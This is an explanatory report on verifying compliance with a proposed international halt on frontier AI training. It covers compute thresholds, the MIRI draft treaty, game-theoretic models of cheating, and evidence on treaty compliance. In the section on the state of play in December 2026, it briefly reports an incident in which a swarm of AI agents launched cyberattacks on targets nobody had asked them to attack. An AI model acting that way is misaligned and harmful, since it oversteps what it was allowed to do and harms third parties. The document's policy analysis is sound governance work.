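# Judging which parties can be trusted in an agreed halt on frontier AI training

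## What a halt on frontier AI training would require and whom it would bind

A halt on frontier AI training is an agreement among states and companies to stop training AI models above a set scale. No such agreement exists. AI companies, researchers and some officials seriously discussed one during 2026, and most of the objections they met were ultimately about who would comply. A state or company that stops while a rival secretly continues loses ground to that rival and is no safer. Each party therefore needs some way to judge whether the others intend to comply.

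### Training, FLOP and the reason for counting chips

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Frontier training produces models at least as capable as the most capable ones in existence.

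The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its computers perform. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and an efficient run achieves about half of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, while sixteen would take about four years.

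A compute threshold is a point on this scale above which an agreement bans training or requires monitoring. Compute serves as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which governments worry about but nobody can reliably predict before the model exists.

Most proposals enforce their thresholds by counting chips. This is practical, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, according to the *Summary* of the same proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work. Software has no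 such bottleneck, since anyone can copy it. Counting chips is not enough, however, because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one, so someone also has to check how the chips are being used.

### The draft agreement

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025 and presented again at the IASEAI conference in 2026, is the most useful reference point because it gives its rules article by article. Its purpose is to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The conditions for ending the agreement include a years-long record of success in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

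The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimated that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore insist that the halt cover every country.

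The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. MIRI lists a lower limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model, presumably because improving a strong model takes less computing than training an equally capable one from scratch. The main limit is strict enough to rule out new runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10^24, although people could keep using models that existed when the agreement took effect.

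A developer planning a monitored run must report its code, data and FLOP estimate to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run, and the Technical Body can pause it if the results look alarming. An Executive Council sits above the Technical Body and decides unanimously. Its only members at first are the United States and China, so each could veto the other's medium-sized training runs and any fundamental change to the rules. This asks a lot of governments that distrust each other, but the drafters think the mutual veto is also why such governments could accept the agreement.

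The draft requires states to locate existing chips, track new ones, and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100 chip, and sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate given above, a cluster just under the limit would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The limit therefore works well against banned training runs but rather poorly against runs that should be monitored.

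Scher and colleagues argue against relying on voluntary chip registration because the United States and China will each assume the other is hiding chips. They want to locate chips through intelligence agencies, supply-chain records and whistleblowers.

A cap on FLOP alone would not hold for long. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would also have to shrink threefold each year. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so after roughly four years a single home computer could do what the 16-chip cluster can do when the agreement is signed. A single invention can also bring a large gain without warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the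 computing needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread across many sites, while permitting narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. It describes restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea" but unavoidable.

The draft aims to stop training before any model can automate much of AI research, but it may already be too late for that. Scher and colleagues say that once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He is in a position to know, since he runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers. If he is right, a halt that covered only training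 runs would still allow existing models to be used to search for better algorithms, which would erode the halt.

### Where to draw the line

Other proposals put the ban at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, which are 10 and 1,000 times higher than 10^24. The table below shows how many H100s a party would need to reach each threshold in 100 days at half of peak speed, and what they would cost at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The last column shows how long it would take, at the threefold yearly trend, for a run of 10^24 FLOP to match what a run at the higher threshold achieves today.

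| Ban line (FLOP) | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Years until 10^24 catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 230 | about $7 million | – |
| 10^25 | about 2,300 | about $70 million | about 2 |
| 10^27 | about 230,000 | about $7 billion | about 6 |

The argument for a low limit on training compute is that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous, a worse error than setting it too low. But a low limit has real drawbacks. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so a ban at 10^24 would hold new models well below a scale that the industry reached in 2023. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities and give up the American lead.

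The choice also changes how much the parties have to trust one another. A party that needs 230,000 chips to cheat has to hide a very large industrial site, while one that needs 230 has to hide only a room. A strict ban, such as one at 10^24, leaves more margin for unexpected advances in algorithms but requires more verification (checking by others that a party does what it agreed to do). The drafters seem to accept this, which is why their chip limit is so low.

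### Whom the rules bind

A treaty binds states, which must in turn bind everyone else. Under the draft, a signatory promises not to do prohibited training or permit it within its jurisdiction, and it must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. A firm could cheat by deceiving its own government, or a government could cheat by using a firm or its own laboratory to deceive the other governments. Evidence that rules out one kind of cheating may be of little help in ruling out the other.

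The ban would affect AI developers first, because it would end the work that most of them compete on. They would keep their existing models and could apply for permission to train smaller ones.

Cloud companies and other owners of data centres would have to move their chips into monitored sites and let inspectors confirm what the chips are doing. If inspectors could not confirm this, the site would have to shut. Owners would also have to know who their customers are, because a party can train a model on rented chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Chinese organisations rent computing power in data centres outside China, and that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice on 16 November 2026.

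Chip firms and their machinery suppliers would have to accept monitoring of their factories or close them. The Technical Body would track every sale or transfer of advanced chips, and none could go ahead without its approval.

The draft would bind some people who do not think of themselves as part of the AI industry. MIRI says sixteen H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The research limits would apply to people with the skills to advance frontier AI, and inspectors would interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these people. States that do not join would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and the draft provides for stronger measures if those fail.

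### Where matters stand in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The subject has since become much more prominent within the AI industry. Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June 2026, and employees of AI companies published a statement on 28 July. Amodei's essay followed in September and its sequel in November.

Amodei asks for pacing, meaning slower progress, and says outright that this does not mean halting model training. Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Besides the acceleration in AI research, he cites an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would have employee-like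 access to each frontier company, and Anthropic has unilaterally committed to admitting them. Second, companies in democracies would have common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. Halting and pacing also require different evidence. Under a halt, inspectors have a number to check, and breaching the limit takes chips and electricity. Under pacing, they have to judge whether a company was careful enough, and a company can fall short even when all its chips are accounted for.

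Some American politicians want more than pacing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, so the remark covers far more than the systems that MIRI wants to prevent. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

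Beijing has used warmer language but committed itself to little, and neither of the statements cited here mentions a limit on training. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and would keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). On 19 November Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

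The US and Chinese governments have a channel for talking about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations. At the Washington summit later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a line for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which match closely, except that the White House writes "SI" throughout and the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

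Expectations for the November round were modest. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary that drew on people close to the talks, expected the two sides to start by defining what counts as a major risk and which incidents they must report. Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and of a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, ten days before the talks were due, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, but public reports up to early December do not make clear whether the round took place.

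The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen yielded one understanding, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but the two governments are far from a verified agreement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

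MIRI expected states to work toward its draft in stages. First, both countries track AI chips at home and agree to limited transparency. Next, they open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Only then do they negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The incident line fits the middle stage. The published wording on it does not cover chips or training runs, which a halt would have to count.

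A coalition trying to achieve a halt would have to judge its members one at a time. It would estimate what each party stands to gain by cheating, and review what that party has promised before and whether it kept its word. It would check the party's own declaration of its chips, sites and training runs, search for omissions, and send inspectors into the laboratories. It would use this evidence to decide how closely to watch each party, and revise the decision as the record grew. It would also need a plan for a party that passes every test and then defects, and a way to respond to suspected violations that allows for the suspect being innocent.

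## Estimate how much each party could gain by breaking the halt

Whether a party keeps a halt depends on what it could gain by cheating as well as on its character, so even a government with a poor record may keep a halt that serves its interests. A government with a good record may break one if it comes to see the halt as a bad deal or thinks its rival has already broken it. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too.

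Anthropic's June report called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A coalition needs a more specific estimate, with at least a rough idea of how large a gain would tempt a party and how much danger would deter it.

### A model of the temptation

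Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple way to estimate this. They had in mind agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been doing, but the arithmetic works for a halt verified by other means. Two powers have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. Once one of them discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement as well, and an unrestricted race follows. The model uses four quantities:

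- U(C) is the value to a party of the agreement holding, with the balance of power roughly as it is now and the major risks avoided. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1 and measure everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, a party thinks winning is twice as good as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI, a war between great powers or catastrophic misuse.
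- P(W|D) is the probability that a party wins the race, if no catastrophe intervenes, given that it was the first to defect.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. A defector therefore gains something only if the race ends safely and it wins, which makes cheating worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. The agreement is stable, meaning that neither party gains by breaking it while the other keeps it, when

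U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the worked example, the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of winning by cheating, P(W|D), is above 1/1.35, or about 0.74. If U(W) is 2 instead, the threshold falls to 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

Both inputs are judgment-based estimates. Aarne and Petrie reason that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. They compromise on 1.5. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the survey answers allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, and probably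 left out lesser catastrophes such as a war over AI.

The value of winning, U(W), is the less certain of the two estimates. *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that his U(W) is higher than 1.5. A halt also means going without the benefits of better AI, so it is worth less to a party than an agreement that lets development continue safely, and this raises U(W) in the model.

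### When cheating never pays

Suppose a defector is certain to win, so that P(W|D) is 1. The stability condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. Dividing by U(W) and rearranging gives

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Above that level of danger, even certain victory is not worth the risk of the race.

Aarne and Petrie print this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from their own inequality. The two versions agree only when U(W) is 2 and both give 0.5. The printed version requires a higher P(doom) than necessary when U(W) is below 2 and is too lenient when U(W) is above 2. Being too lenient is the worse mistake for a coalition. With U(W) at 4 and P(doom) at 0.3, the agreement would count as stable whatever the odds of winning, yet a party sure of victory would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from cheating, almost three times the value of cooperating. The error does not affect the 0.74 in their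 example.

| U(W) | Highest safe chance of winning if P(doom) is 0.1 | Highest safe chance of winning if P(doom) is 0.3 | P(doom) above which cheating never pays | Misprinted version, 1/U(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches the corrected threshold from a different starting point. It sets the value of the present situation at 0 and compares how bad doom would be with how good winning would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable. That ratio corresponds to a U(W) of only about 1.1 in Aarne and Petrie's units. Their own figure of 1.5 implies that doom is just twice as bad as winning is good, so a reader who thinks extinction is worse than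 that would use a lower figure.

### What detection can and cannot do

Faster detection lowers P(W|D) by shortening the defector's head start. If the rival finds out within days and resumes training, the two are nearly level and P(W|D) is close to 0.5. If it finds out only after a year, the defector may be too far ahead to catch.

How much a party gains by breaking the halt also depends on how quickly its rival can respond. Aarne and Petrie compare an agreement that relies on verification with one in which the chips themselves refuse to do forbidden work. If the chips are locked, a party that secretly learns to break the locks keeps its advantage until its rival can unlock its own chips. An agreement that relies on verification may be less tempting to break, because the rival can leave it more easily and respond sooner.

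*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a country has to respond. In its main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. But both countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the halt, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. After a year of compliance the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project would find one begun at the start of the halt before the follower caught up, but would be too late for one begun a year into it, even though the visible gap had not changed.

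The time is even shorter for near-equals. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing capacity would need only 4.4 months from the start. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of real countries, so the direction of these results deserves more weight than the exact figures. Limits on chip production would presumably slow the decline.

Between equals, even instant detection cannot push P(W|D) below 0.5. At that level, the agreement is stable only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 2, so with P(doom) at 0.1, U(W) must be below about 2.2. A party with a U(W) of 4 would expect 1.8 from an open race and only 1 from the halt, so no inspection regime could make it want to comply. The coalition would have to convince it that the race is more dangerous than it thinks or offer it a better deal.

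A more dangerous race does not always deter cheating, either. Aarne and Petrie assume that the victim of cheating will start racing again, but a victim that thinks the race will probably kill everyone may prefer to stay paused. In Gan's scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader at first does better by staying paused even after it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to resume training is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible after about six months, once safety research has made a race more survivable.

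### Leaders and laggards

Suppose the party that is ahead has an 80% chance of winning a race. On Aarne and Petrie's example values, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. They say, correctly, that joining may still suit the leader on plausible values, but this requires a P(doom) above about 0.17. The laggard, with a 20% chance, expects only 0.27 from racing and should welcome the halt. If the leader hesitates, the laggard could offer it concessions that make cooperation worth more than 1.

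Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, conclude almost the opposite. In their model, each state chooses either to pause for safety or to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it races and wins. The thresholds here are for their winner-takes-all case with little technological uncertainty, assuming the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both sides behave alike. By their formulas, the leader will pause even while the laggard races if it thinks catastrophe is at least about as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will join a pausing leader only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which they call Subversion.

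The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to the lead. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement preserves the balance of power, so a leader that signs gives up a victory it could probably have had. Roussel and colleagues assume that somebody still wins in the end when both sides pause, probably the party that was already ahead, so the laggard's restraint only makes its own defeat safer.

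Either the United States or China could have more to gain by breaking a real halt, depending on its terms. The United States would give up more in a halt that lasted for decades and shared the benefits of existing models, while China would give up more in a short one that left the United States ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A coalition should therefore estimate each party's temptation from the terms of the agreement rather than assume that the country behind is more likely to cheat.

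The same reasoning suggests that pacing is easier to keep than a halt. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, whatever they do. They choose only whether to hurry. The first to arrive gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one hurries, the slower one still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. Hurrying also adds danger, which imposes a loss of c on both countries. Before subtracting c, a country that hurries while the other does not gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, neither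 country has a reason to hurry as long as it expects the other to hold back.

If a country could detect a rival's acceleration early enough to respond, x would approach one half and the temptation would disappear, however large the prize. A halt is harder because no one gets the prize. In the formula, promising the runner-up a share of the benefits would also reduce the temptation, by narrowing the gap between A and B.

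### Where the model is too simple

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing to a rival is not as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover, although they score both as 0. Suppose losing is worth 0.5, half as much as the agreement. With their other values unchanged, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a failed gamble is now less bad. The threshold above which cheating is never worthwhile does not change, since the value of losing is irrelevant to a party certain of winning. Some writers would keep the value of losing close to 0. An essay in Lawfare warns that second place could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered military dominance.

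The parties may also disagree about the danger. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that American AI leaders think runaway self-improvement could be close, while Chinese companies, with less computing power and slower progress, think it is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to share that view and worry more about social and political stability, although Chan sees limited signs that they are taking large-scale threats more seriously. Suppose Washington put P(doom) at 0.3 and Beijing put it at 0.02, and both had a U(W) of 1.5. The United States would comply until its chance of winning by cheating reached 95%, but China would comply only until its chance reached 68%. Because an agreement can be stable for one party and not for the other, a coalition has to do the calculation separately for each party, using that party's own beliefs.

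Cheating also comes in degrees. Aarne and Petrie describe a range from private research into defeating the verification system to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Small violations deserve more attention than they get in the model. A team quietly working on better algorithms adds little danger by itself, so fear of catastrophe does little to discourage it, but its work improves the party's odds if the halt later collapses. A defector that gets far enough ahead can also slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety. That lowers P(doom) for the defector, so cheating could be worthwhile even at the level of danger where the algebra rules it out.

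An estimate made when a party joins needs revising as the technology advances. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Sytsma and Moon model rivals that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. They find that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but that only detection deters a party whose sole aim is to reach AGI first. As the rivals come to believe AGI is near, even detection deters less, because little time remains to punish a cheater.

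### When the party is a firm

These models represent each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that governments guide what companies do. But companies own most of the relevant chips and employ most of the relevant people, and their gains and losses from breaking the halt differ from their governments'.

A firm that loses the race faces bankruptcy or a takeover, which is much less severe than the conquest a state might fear. It would also bear only a small part of the harm from most catastrophes short of extinction, whereas a government has to answer for a whole population. Both differences make gambling more attractive to a firm. But a firm under a halt could keep selling its existing models, save the cost of training new ones and stop worrying that a competitor will overtake it.

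A firm that needs to raise money next year may cheat even if the halt would leave it better off in ten years, because its investors may not wait that long. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* noted in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The blog Continuations, which favours a slowdown, expects a slowdown to set off a stock market correction. The News Wire article compares the pressure on AI firms with the case of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The comparison is apt because the main risk a firm poses to a coalition is that it will hide its cheating from its own regulator.

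Executives have personal stakes too. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author thinks heads of laboratories may well take this into account.

Staff affect both how much a firm would gain by cheating and whether it could keep the cheating secret. A halt bans the work that many researchers were hired to do, and some would leave for a government project or a country outside the agreement. Losing them would make it harder for the firm to restart, which gives it more reason to break the halt early. But a secret training run needs skilled staff who understand what they are doing, and any who leave could reveal it. Unlike a state, a firm cannot classify the project or imprison people who reveal it. A firm's chance of cheating successfully is therefore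 probably lower than a state's, unless the state is helping.

A firm's own government can fine it, take its chips or prosecute its managers, and nobody can do that to the United States or China. Where a government enforces the halt, the expected penalty may well outweigh anything the firm could gain. But the same government may want the firm to cheat. Goldstein describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, and cites reports that the company had placed engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A government with that much influence over a company could order it to keep training in secret. The firm's incentives would then hardly matter, and the coalition should estimate what the state could gain and lose by cheating.

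Sytsma and Moon argue that a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove it is complying, even if it is sincere. They recommend that states introduce licences, audits, incident reports and registries of computing power at home before there is any agreement to verify. A coalition estimating a state's temptation to break the halt should therefore also ask what the state's firms could gain by breaking it without the government's knowledge.

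### Whether a halt can suit both powers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length the best-known case against a deal, which Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He thinks governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. In his view, arms control would not last because "breakout" would be too easy and the fear of it too strong. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to firing it. A victim would have no time to retaliate, so he thinks deterrence fails unless P(doom) is well above 50%.

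The post replies that 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, that is, if U(W) is 2. The threshold already assumes that a lone defector will win, so Ash's point about retaliation does not raise it. This seems right, but it moves the dispute from the structure of the game to the numbers, and Aschenbrenner could answer that governments will put U(W) far above 2.

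*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds that people want to race because they expect superintelligence to confer a decisive military advantage, but if it does, a race also increases the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the technology. Whatever raises U(W) therefore also raises P(doom). The paper concludes that the powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. The argument helps, but P(doom) has to rise steeply to offset a higher U(W). If U(W) doubles from 1.5 to 3, P(doom) has to rise from 0.1 to 0.55 to keep the temptation the same.

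Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put more weight on verification and enforcement to make defection less likely. They expect that frontier AI may keep needing large clusters that are relatively easy to monitor. That assumption is fair for a ban at 10^27 FLOP but not for one at 10^24 FLOP, which a few hundred chips could break. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. Under the plan described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown.

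Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments increasingly perceive the danger. Their evidence consists largely of open letters, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the safety institutes that followed the Bletchley summit. This evidence is not very persuasive about the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the polls do not cover Chinese leaders.

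So a halt could serve both powers, but only if their leaders hold beliefs they do not currently express. American leaders talk as if U(W) were very high, and Chinese leaders act as if P(doom) were low. These beliefs can change, and some are promoted by people who stand to gain from them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017 and presents evidence that the race story may misrepresent China's priorities. An estimate of U(W) based on politicians' speeches would partly measure how persuasive they have found that story.

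## Assess each party's promises and past conduct before it joins

Two parties with the same temptation to cheat may still behave differently. Before inspections begin, a coalition can look at what each party has promised and whether it kept earlier promises. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the parties most willing to sign a halt may be those with the least to give up.

### What a signature is worth

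Political scientists have used data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to argue over this problem. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict current-account payments, which include payments for imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable countries that had not. She reasoned that a government stakes its reputation on compliance when it accepts the article.

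Von Stein (2005) challenged this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysing Simmons's data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. The IMF usually waits until a country has cut its restrictions before urging it to sign, so the signatories were a selected group. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. During those four years they behaved much like countries that had already signed. Von Stein then modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict together, so that an unmeasured quality such as political will could influence both. The estimated effect of the treaty fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that the commitment itself did little.

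Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a treaty would seriously harm a government's interests, mostly governments that intend to comply will sign it, and the prospect of that harm will hold them back when they are later tempted to break it. A government may also change its behaviour before signing because it plans to sign, and that change is then partly an effect of the treaty.

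Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. For a country one year past its last restriction, von Stein's model estimated an effect of 13 points with the correction for selection and 16 without it. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, mainly how the model handled the passage of time. They then matched 42 to 47 of 66 signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar over the previous four years. In the year after signing, a signatory was 24 points less likely to have restrictions than its match, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43.

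The reply makes a good case that selection does not explain away the treaty's effect, but the interval is very wide, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. The matched signatories were also unusual because they had changed little before they signed. Since the IMF has generally refused to let a country sign while it still has restrictions, some of the effect may come from the entry rule rather than the promise.

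A coalition could copy that entry rule and require each party to stop frontier training before it joins. This would show that the party can stop, but not whether it will keep to the halt when that means giving up more. A party that signed only because the halt already suited it will comply as long as the halt suits it. If it would also lose something by breaking its word, it has a reason to keep complying after its circumstances change.

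### Easy treaties and hard ones

States keep most of the treaties they sign, often with little enforcement, and some scholars inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered them in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She counts mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and finds equally few in both. She decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that her own orchestras now play easier pieces.

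Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and they argue that most treaties are shallow. In their model, two countries agree to cut tariffs that start at 100%. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, though the pattern should hold more widely.

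A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would require a very large change in behavior, since it would end the main activity of the firms it binds. A state's high rate of compliance with ordinary treaties is therefore poor evidence that it would keep this one. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) seems to go too far in arguing that complying governments would have no way to enforce a pause on a large, powerful state. In Downs and colleagues' model, the victim punishes a cheat by retaliating in kind, which requires no authority over the cheat. But this deters only if the cheat expects the victim to follow through.

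### Which parts of a state's record count

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations. Diplomats and lawyers often write as if it had only one, which any broken promise would damage. Downs and Jones compare a state to a teenager who makes a mess of building a website for a neighbour. She will not let him tutor her daughter in programming, but if she has known him for years and found him reliable, she will still let him look after her house.

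Under their rule, a state's breach should reduce trust only in agreements that the state values no more than the one it broke, and where the burden of complying fluctuates for similar reasons. This is because a state defects when the burden of complying outweighs what the agreement is worth to it, so it gives up low-value agreements first.

If a state once broke a fisheries treaty because its trawler owners were going bankrupt, that is almost no evidence of how it would behave under a halt. A secret weapons programme that the state began in breach of a treaty, because it feared a rival was doing the same, is much stronger evidence, since the same fear could lead it to train a model in secret. That breach is more worrying still if the state valued the weapons treaty more than it values the halt.

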